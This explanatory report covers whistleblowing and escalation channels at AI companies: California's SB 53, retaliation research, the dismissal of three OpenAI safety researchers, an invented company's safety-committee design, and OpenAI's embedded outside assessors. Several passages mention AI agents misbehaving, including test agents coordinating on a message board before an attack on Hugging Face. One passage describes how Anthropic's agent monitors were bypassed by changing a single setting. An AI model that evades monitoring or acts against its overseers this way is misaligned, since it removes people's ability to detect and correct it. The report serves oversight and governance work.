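California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has regulated internal reporting since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with about 10²⁶ computing operations or more. METR (2026) explains that stricter rules apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Sidley reproduces the official text, which contains these rules on reporting:

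| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging or retaliation | All frontier developers | The company may not prevent or punish a covered employee's report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over that employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Notice of rights | All frontier developers | Clear notice to all covered employees, for example on permanent display at work or in writing each year |
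| Anonymous channel | Large frontier developers | A "reasonable internal process" for covered employees who report in good faith |
| Answer to the reporter | Large frontier developers | A monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done |
| Report to the top | Large frontier developers | Officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least once each quarter |

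A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and harm from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The report must concern a violation of the act's AI safety rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

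A leak of customers' details is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk, so the engineer testing the customer-service model couldn't rely on the rules about such risks. California's older whistleblower law might help, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes the employer has broken a law, and the leak may violate privacy law.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. Depending on how broadly it is read, it could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. SB 53 leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts would have covered contractors, directors and officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

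LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to send an anonymous report through the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" it to have a claim if the company retaliates. For example, someone at OpenAI could have reported in good faith in May 2026 that test agents were using a message board. If a manager had then identified and punished the reporter, the reporter might have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the law's scale, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone.

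Quarterly reports to directors are also too slow for an emergency, so severe reports should reach a director within a day. About six weeks passed between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. A company that reported to its directors only at the end of each quarter could have met the legal deadline and still left them uninformed for most of those six weeks.

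If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. But the law doesn't prohibit sharing it, so the company's own rules should forbid it. The law doesn't mention safety committees, so a staff committee or an outside advisory board has no right to see the reports unless the company gives it one.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, a lawsuit is a more serious threat than the state's fine. LawAI notes that the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

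The channel rules appear to be unchanged since they took effect. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) lists only the original act in the history of the section that defines covered employees. The main changes highlighted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) include new rules for AI auditors but none for whistleblowers. The state published further proposals on 18 November 2026, which are not yet law. They include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53's weaknesses could also matter outside California, since the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

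### Evidence on internal reports and retaliation

The largest study of internal reporting uses data from NAVEX, the company that runs Anthropic's anonymous platform. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports from employees of US public companies. Companies whose staff made more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and pay less in government fines. In a 2018 summary of their research, Welch and Stubben estimated that a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the system had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

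This is good evidence that many reports are not a sign of a bad company. It is weaker evidence that a channel prevents harm. As with the cautious banks, honest managers could explain both the extra reports and the fewer lawsuits. In that case, another company could buy the same software and see no benefit. The lawsuits also mostly concern ordinary business misconduct, and nobody has published a comparable study of AI companies.

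Estimates of retaliation vary widely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees named as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

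These figures measure different things. Dyck and colleagues looked at major scandals in which an employee had cost the company a great deal. The surveys count what employees perceived, which can include being left out of meetings. A rise from 44% to 79% in three years seems too large to reflect managers' behaviour alone. Even the lowest figure is high enough that an engineer could reasonably hesitate to put their name on a report.

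The Merit Systems Protection Board found that employees deciding whether to make a report cared more about whether their agency would act on it than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. That is a good reason for SB 53's monthly updates. A company that promises confidentiality but never says what happened to a report will probably receive fewer reports.

Retaliation is also hard to prove in a single case. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise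 their own concerns.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summaries will give the public some of its first figures on such reports from AI companies. They won't include concerns that staff raised only inside their companies, so a low number could mean that internal channels work well or that employees are afraid to go to the state.

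### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reasons.

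The researchers give a different explanation for each case. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said publicly that the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

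Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang's case concerned an executive's e-mail, which she could read because she had been helping with recruitment. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

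The three also deny leaking information for a news article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours that they shared a memo meant for the board, but write that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. Both could be sincere, since OpenAI may have had clear general rules on confidential information but no settled rule on what its staff could tell METR. The company could help resolve this by publishing the rules that applied in August. It should be able to do this without revealing what anyone shared.

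The public record doesn't establish that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers, or that the researchers mishandled information. Nobody has published the messages or the investigation's findings. OpenAI says safety had nothing to do with the firings, but that is its own account of its motives. Passing information to a safety evaluator can be both useful safety work and a breach of confidentiality.

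SB 53 would give the researchers limited protection. It doesn't cover reports to METR, because METR is a private nonprofit. It might cover Balesni's conversations with OpenAI's directors, but only if he was telling them about a danger or violation that the law covers.

The letter warns that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal until the previous week. Its writers had already left and had an interest in how people saw their dismissal, so their word isn't enough to show how widespread the fear is. But the fear is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which message got a colleague dismissed will tend to avoid sending anything similar, even if the company had good reasons for the dismissal.

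OpenAI could measure the effect by having an outside firm survey its safety staff anonymously and by comparing the number of concerns they raised before and after October. It could also set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the researchers asked. For each outside evaluator, the rules could list what staff may share freely, what needs approval, and who must answer approval requests the same day.

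A safety committee should also hear from both sides before the company dismisses anyone who does safety work or has recently used the protected channel. The committee has much less chance to correct a mistake if it only receives a letter after the dismissal. If the company fears a leak, it can suspend the person's access immediately and keep paying them during the review. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's committee reviewed these three cases beforehand.

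### Objections to bypassing managers

Managers may reasonably fear that a protected channel will weaken them. A team lead can't run a project if engineers appeal every decision, and may have been able to resolve the engineer's concern in five minutes. The channel should therefore ask whether the employee has spoken to the manager, without requiring it. The person handling the report can then raise the issue with the manager without naming the source, unless the report is about the manager or the details would reveal who sent it. The manager can still assign work and make ordinary decisions during the review. Only a written rule, such as the committee's veto over leaks of customers' details, should take a decision away from the manager.

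Some complaints will be weak. In NAVEX's benchmark for 2023, the median was about 1.6 reports per 100 employees, and companies confirmed a little under half of those they investigated. At that rate, a company with 400 employees would receive about six reports a year in total, on subjects from harassment to false expenses. Even if four proved groundless, checking them would take far less time than investigating one serious incident. Checking can be easier if employees use a short form to state what they saw, where the record is, and what would show that the concern is mistaken.

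Employees may also complain for selfish reasons, such as getting back at a manager who refused them a promotion. But a resentful engineer can still be right about a leak, and rerunning the test will settle the question. The company should check the claim first and punish someone for a complaint only if they knowingly lied. It should still be able to discipline them for something unrelated, and SB 53's rules on court orders also separate discipline for a complaint from discipline for other reasons.

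Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because a report about a dangerous model may contain instructions for misusing it or details that a competitor would want. The company can keep the evidence on its own systems and include only its location in the report. Two or three trained people would have permission to open the evidence, and the software would log each access. A good internal channel may also prevent leaks, since an engineer who gets a proper answer has less reason to call a journalist.

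Some reports will go to officials anyway. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. Officials also need enough expertise to recognise which details are dangerous. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

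When only a few people know about a problem, whoever reports it is easier to identify. If only four people saw a failed test, a manager who reads a report about it has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, and the writing style may identify the author. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify many reporters and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. A company's own policy should forbid it. The investigator can also request all the team's recent test records, instead of only the one in the report, so that the request doesn't point to a single person.

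Company lawyers may prefer that staff not write their concerns down, because a plaintiff could later use a report to prove that the company knew about a danger. A written warning that managers ignored would look terrible in court. But having no record is also risky. The Blue Bell directors got into legal trouble partly because their minutes contained no sign that they had heard about food safety problems. Large frontier developers have to give their directors the reports in any case.

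The best protection is to answer each report. The file should state what the investigator checked, what the company decided and when it fixed the problem. Lawyers can give their advice in a separate document, which may be confidential, but including the underlying facts there generally doesn't make those facts confidential. LawAI adds that staff may hesitate to use a channel run by the legal department, because its lawyers represent the company, not the person reporting. A safety committee member or an outside investigator should therefore receive the report, with a lawyer available to advise. The employee should know from the start that this lawyer works for the company.

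## A worked design for a mid-sized company and how to test it

The invented company in this example sells software to online shops, employs 300 engineers and starts 40 AI projects a quarter. One of those projects, a customer-service model, leaked customers' details to other customers. The board now wants to replace the AI safety committee, which met every quarter, with one that has direct lines to the engineers and the directors.

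Many companies have no committee to replace. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) cites a worldwide survey of 670 people in which 39% said their organisation had an AI governance committee. It also cites an Australian survey in which 77% of organisations thought they could design and build responsible AI, but only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for it.

### The charter

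Spink and Davis of the University of Technology Sydney find that dedicated committees tend to have a written charter, one intake process for all AI projects, members from across the business, and approval rules that get stricter as the risk rises. Their guidance describes what companies do without testing whether it works. The invented charter uses their list and adds rights that stop managers from blocking or rewriting what the committee hears.

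| Subject | What the charter says |
|---|---|
| Membership | There are five members: two engineers who have designed and run model tests, a lawyer, a customer-support manager and one outsider. Nobody reviews their own team's product. Managers must free each member from other work for two hours a week |
| Access to records | Members and their staff can open any test result, transcript or incident log without asking a manager. An executive who withholds a record must give the directors a written reason within two days |
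| Review triggers | Every project team answers ten factual questions. A project gets a full review if the system can read customers' records, spend money or contact people outside the company. Any test in which a model reveals one customer's data to another goes to the committee at once |
| Time limits | The committee's staff check a severe finding within four working hours. If an executive disputes the committee's decision, two named directors settle it within one working day, and the feature stays off until they do |
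| Private sessions | The chair meets the directors at every board meeting with no executives in the room, even if there is nothing to report |
| Written answers | The committee can veto any system that leaks customers' details, before or after launch. On everything else it gives advice, and the responsible executive must sign a written answer before the launch |
| The chair's post | The board appoints the chair for three years and sets the chair's pay. Removing the chair takes two-thirds of the directors, and they may not do it because of what the committee decided. A chair who came from another job in the company can return to it |

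The private sessions happen at every board meeting because a chair's request for one would alert the executives that something was wrong. The right to return to an old job protects employees who expect to stay at the company after their term ends. Without it, a chair who stops a launch in the third year could be out of work the following year.

The records clause resembles a rule that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes for outside evaluators at AI companies. The company would have to give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them that reason. A manager then couldn't block a request by never answering it.

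Spink and Davis describe committees that a senior executive chairs or sponsors. In the invented company, the finance director sponsors the committee and defends its budget but has no vote. A chair who was an executive might get faster answers from other executives, but the chair's sessions with the directors would then have an executive in the room.

Spink and Davis also advise companies to expect their governance structures to change. The board therefore reviews the charter every year, but it stays in force until the board votes to change it. If the charter had an expiry date, executives could end the committee by keeping the renewal off the agenda.

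### The committee's hours

At this company, a one-hour screening is enough for most projects, but about a quarter also need a full review, which takes 12 hours.

| Each quarter | Hours |
|---|---|
| 40 screenings at 1 hour | 40 |
| 10 full reviews at 12 hours | 120 |
| Total work | 160 |
| Time available: 5 members at 2 hours a week for 13 weeks | 130 |
| Shortfall | 30 |

The real shortfall is larger because members also have to meet. A weekly one-hour meeting of all five takes 65 of their 130 hours, which leaves time for the 40 screenings and only two full reviews.

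Hiring one full-time reviewer is better than narrowing the company's triggers until only two projects a quarter qualify for a full review. Narrowing them would be cheap, but the committee would know little more about the other eight projects than their teams' answers to ten questions. After holidays, training and administration, the reviewer might have 25 hours a week, or 325 a quarter. Doing all the screenings and the first eight hours of each full review would take 120 of those hours, leaving about 200 for rerunning tests, reading raw records and checking whether teams had met earlier conditions. Committee members would do the last four hours of each full review, 40 in total, and still have 25 hours left for urgent findings and disputes.

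Quarterly totals also don't show busy weeks. If half the projects arrive in the last three weeks of a quarter, they need 80 hours of work in that time. The members have only 30 hours, and meetings take 15 of those. The reviewer adds 75 hours, which brings the available time to 90 hours, so the committee can just keep up.

The problem would return as the company grew. Spink and Davis warn that a central body that makes every AI decision can become a bottleneck, and they describe larger companies that decide high-risk cases centrally and leave the rest to business units. At 80 projects a quarter, the invented company could hire a second reviewer or train engineers in each division to do the screenings.

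### One finding, from an engineer to the directors and back

A year later, the customer-service model also answers the phone in a trial with one shop that gets 400 calls a day. An engineer testing the next version finds that when a caller gets one digit of an order number wrong, the model sometimes reads out the address on a stranger's order.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The engineer hears the first leak. By the end of the test, the model has leaked an address in 6 of 50 calls |
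| 10:40 | She files the finding with the recordings and her main doubt, which is that all the callers had synthetic voices. The software sends it to the committee's reviewer and the product manager at the same moment |
| 13:00 | The reviewer repeats 20 calls, hears two leaks and confirms that the trial runs the same code |
| 14:00 | The chair tells the head of product to switch off the trial, and the team does so within minutes |
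| 16:00 | The head of product objects in writing because the shop has nobody else to answer its calls that week |
| 17:00 | The chair sends the two named directors the finding, the recordings and the objection, all unedited |
| Tuesday, 9:30 | The directors question the engineer, the chair and the head of product |
| 11:00 | They let the model answer questions about opening hours and returns, but with no access to orders |
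| 12:00 | The engineer's team receives the decision, the reason for it and the test for restoring access, which is no leaks in 3,000 new calls |

The committee learned of the problem 40 minutes after the engineer did, and the engineer received the directors' decision 26 hours after she heard the first leak.

The directors also needed to know how much harm the trial could do. If one caller in 20 gets a digit wrong, the shop gets about 20 such calls a day. At the rate in the engineer's test, two or three of those callers would hear a stranger's address each day. That is far less than 12% of all calls, but still too many to accept for a week.

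The engineer suggested the compromise because she knew the model could explain the returns policy without opening an order. If the directors had heard only from the chair and the head of product, they would probably have had to choose between keeping the trial off and turning it fully back on.

This timetable is optimistic. Both directors could have been on a plane, or the engineer could have blamed the synthetic voices and reported nothing. A drill would expose the travel problem fairly easily, but it's much harder to test whether someone will recognise a real fault.

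### A 20-person firm and a frontier developer

In a 20-person firm, a five-member committee would include a quarter of the staff. Spink and Davis suggest a lean version for small organisations, with one accountable executive, a small working group or outside advisers, and standard templates. If the firm buys all its AI, the executive can keep a one-page list of the tools and what each may access. An outside adviser, paid for perhaps a day each quarter, can take calls from any employee. If the founder is also the only director, the adviser may be the only person staff can go to with a complaint about the founder, but the founder can end the adviser's contract.

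The firm's most important line runs to its supplier, because the firm can't see how the supplier tested the model. The contract should name someone at the supplier to answer safety questions, and it should require the supplier to report incidents and changes to the model. Staff can also write 30 test questions based on their work and rerun them after every change. If all 30 answers are fine, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the test catches only large problems.

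A company that trains the most capable models needs much more than the invented company's charter provides. Triggers have to apply during training and internal testing, and time limits have to be closer to OpenAI's 30 minutes than to four working hours. The committee needs full-time staff who are on call at night and have their own computing power.

It also needs outsiders to look for gaps that its own staff overlook. In March 2026, as Charnock and colleagues describe, an employee of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing one setting let an agent avoid them entirely. A committee that read every monitoring report would not have found this, because the reports left out the unmonitored traffic.

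METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also compared companies. It assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A committee can use such a comparison to ask why another company monitors something that its own company does not.

### Planted concerns

The simplest way to test a line is to send a message through it. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School did this with nearly 250 large US companies (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018). Over two months, he sent each company's ethics hotline four questions, about manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination, and checked for an answer about two weeks after each.

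*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) found that a fifth of the companies in its sample had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an e-mail address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. But over 90% answered in time. This suggests that hotlines fail more often because nobody has checked them than because companies ignore the messages. The sample left out small companies, which probably have worse hotlines.

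An answer doesn't show that anyone investigated. When Soltes asked about the bribe, companies whose characteristics predicted weak internal controls were more likely to say, without asking for details, that it was fine to go ahead.

His method is also useful to a company that wants to test itself without lying to its staff. He described things that might happen, using words such as "suppose", so that nobody would start an expensive investigation. Compliance officers told him that his first drafts were too precise and well formatted to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual. A safety committee should also write its test reports casually, because engineers don't write polished reports at the end of a long day.

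The invented company could test the design by planting 12 false concerns a year. Some would go through the protected channel, half of them anonymously. Others would be failed tests hidden among a team's ordinary results, to see whether anyone forwards them. One director would keep a list of the planted concerns. The company would tell staff that it runs such tests, reveal each one within two days and never punish anyone for missing one. It also shouldn't let a planted concern shut down a live product, or staff may assume that the next real alarm is a test.

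Twelve tests are enough to find a broken link but too few to measure how reliable the line is. If 11 of the 12 planted concerns arrive, the true arrival rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The tests also can't show whether a frightened engineer would use the line, because the person sending the planted concerns has nothing to fear.

### Escalation drills

In a drill, people act out a whole emergency. US nuclear plants have to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the signs becoming available, and notify state and local authorities within another 15. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks and publishes how often each plant's staff do this correctly and on time, mostly in drills, and increases its oversight of any plant that scores below 90% over two years. AI companies could copy the time limits and the published score.

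The invented company's drill might start at four o'clock on a Friday, when the head of product is on holiday. The chair gives the on-call engineer a severe finding and times the response. The team checks whether the engineer knows whom to call, whether anyone has the directors' mobile numbers, and whether the person on duty can switch off the feature or only the head of product has permission. The team should press the real switch on a copy of the product, since people tend to assume that a switch works.

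People do better when they know a drill is coming. Charnock and colleagues note that scheduled outside reviews similarly give a company time to tidy its documents and influence how its staff behave. They add that unannounced inspections are standard in food hygiene and drug manufacturing, but cost more because staff have to drop what they are doing. The invented company could announce one drill a year for training and run another without warning.

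A good score can also come from easy scenarios. A drill with an obvious leak tests whether people can follow the procedure, but not whether they know when to start it. A drill based on OpenAI's message board would test that, because the first sign there was odd behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Tracing incidents backward

A committee can also start from an incident and look for the first person who noticed something. When investigators at the security company ADT examined a theft scheme, they found more than seven calls to the ethics hotline about it, going back two years. ADT lost over $100,000. Its audit manager, whom Soltes quotes, estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

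For each incident, the invented company's reviewer would write down who knew what and when, whom they told, and what the message left out. The reviewer should do the same for a few near misses, because a warning that arrived in time shows which route worked.

Hindsight is the main problem. Once people know that a model leaked addresses, an engineer's comment from March that "order lookup is a bit flaky" looks like a warning. The reviewer should search for similar comments that led to nothing. If there are 200, a rule that sends every such comment to the committee would produce mostly false alarms. The search also misses anything people said but never wrote down.

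### Staff surveys and regular measures

A staff survey is more useful if it asks people whether they saw something in the past three months that the committee should have heard about, and whether they told anyone. Most surveys ask whether people feel able to speak up, and an engineer who has never had anything to report can honestly say yes.

If 210 of the 300 engineers answer the survey, and 12 of the 30 who report seeing a problem say they told nobody, the committee has probably missed several problems. But the 90 who didn't answer may include the most frightened people. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for any team small enough that a manager could guess who said what.

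The committee also needs figures it can track from quarter to quarter. Occupational Health & Safety's *What Your Board Is Not Asking You* (2026) argues that safety reports to boards cover past events and staff activity, but seldom show when the company is getting worse at preventing serious harm. The measures below show this better, but each can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
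| Time from first observation to committee notice | Staff may date the observation from the day they understood it, and problems that nobody reports never enter the figure |
| Share of planted concerns that arrive intact | Staff may learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Number of concerns that staff raise | A fall can mean fewer problems or more fear |
| Time until the person who raised a concern gets an answer | A quick reply may say only that someone is looking into it |
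| Share of the committee's advice that executives accept | A timid committee that recommends only what executives already want will score 100% |
| Share of drills that finish on time | Easy scenarios raise it |

Time to committee notice is the most useful of these measures and the hardest to measure. Not For Private Gain notes that a team at OpenAI first saw the agents' message board without understanding its significance. The delay is weeks if counted from that first sighting, but could look short if counted from when someone filed a report. The committee should record both dates.

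Averages can also hide a long delay. If nine findings take an hour each to reach the committee and one takes 60 days, the median is one hour and the mean is about six days. Neither figure reveals the 60-day delay, which is the one the directors should ask about.

Directors may also misread a high number of concerns as a bad sign. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* found that more reports were associated with fewer lawsuits, so halving the number of reports is the wrong goal for a manager to promise.

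### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A company that designs both a direct line and the test for it can overlook the same gap in both. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first "embedded assessors", outsiders from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work inside the company.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help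 OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

**Access.** Depending on the assessment, OpenAI may provide unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the individual assessors but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

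Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

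The approval rule is the programme's biggest weakness as a direct line, because an engineer with an unwelcome finding can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. Access to Slack would help less than it seems, since Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them.

Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This gives the committee a source of information that doesn't depend on executives.

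**Publication.** Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These limits protect readers from office rumours, but they also prevent Apollo from publicly contradicting OpenAI's account on an employee's word alone.

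Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because the Hugging Face incident began in an internal test. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it doesn't justify making the committee wait for the report.

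These terms are better than some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. These terms still fall well short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend: a continuous presence, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as the company's staff who do similar work. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

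The invented company could afford a small version, such as two outside testers for two weeks a year. The testers could begin by planting a few concerns of their own, without telling the director who keeps the company's list. They would choose which engineers to interview and send their full report to the committee, the directors and the executives on the same day.
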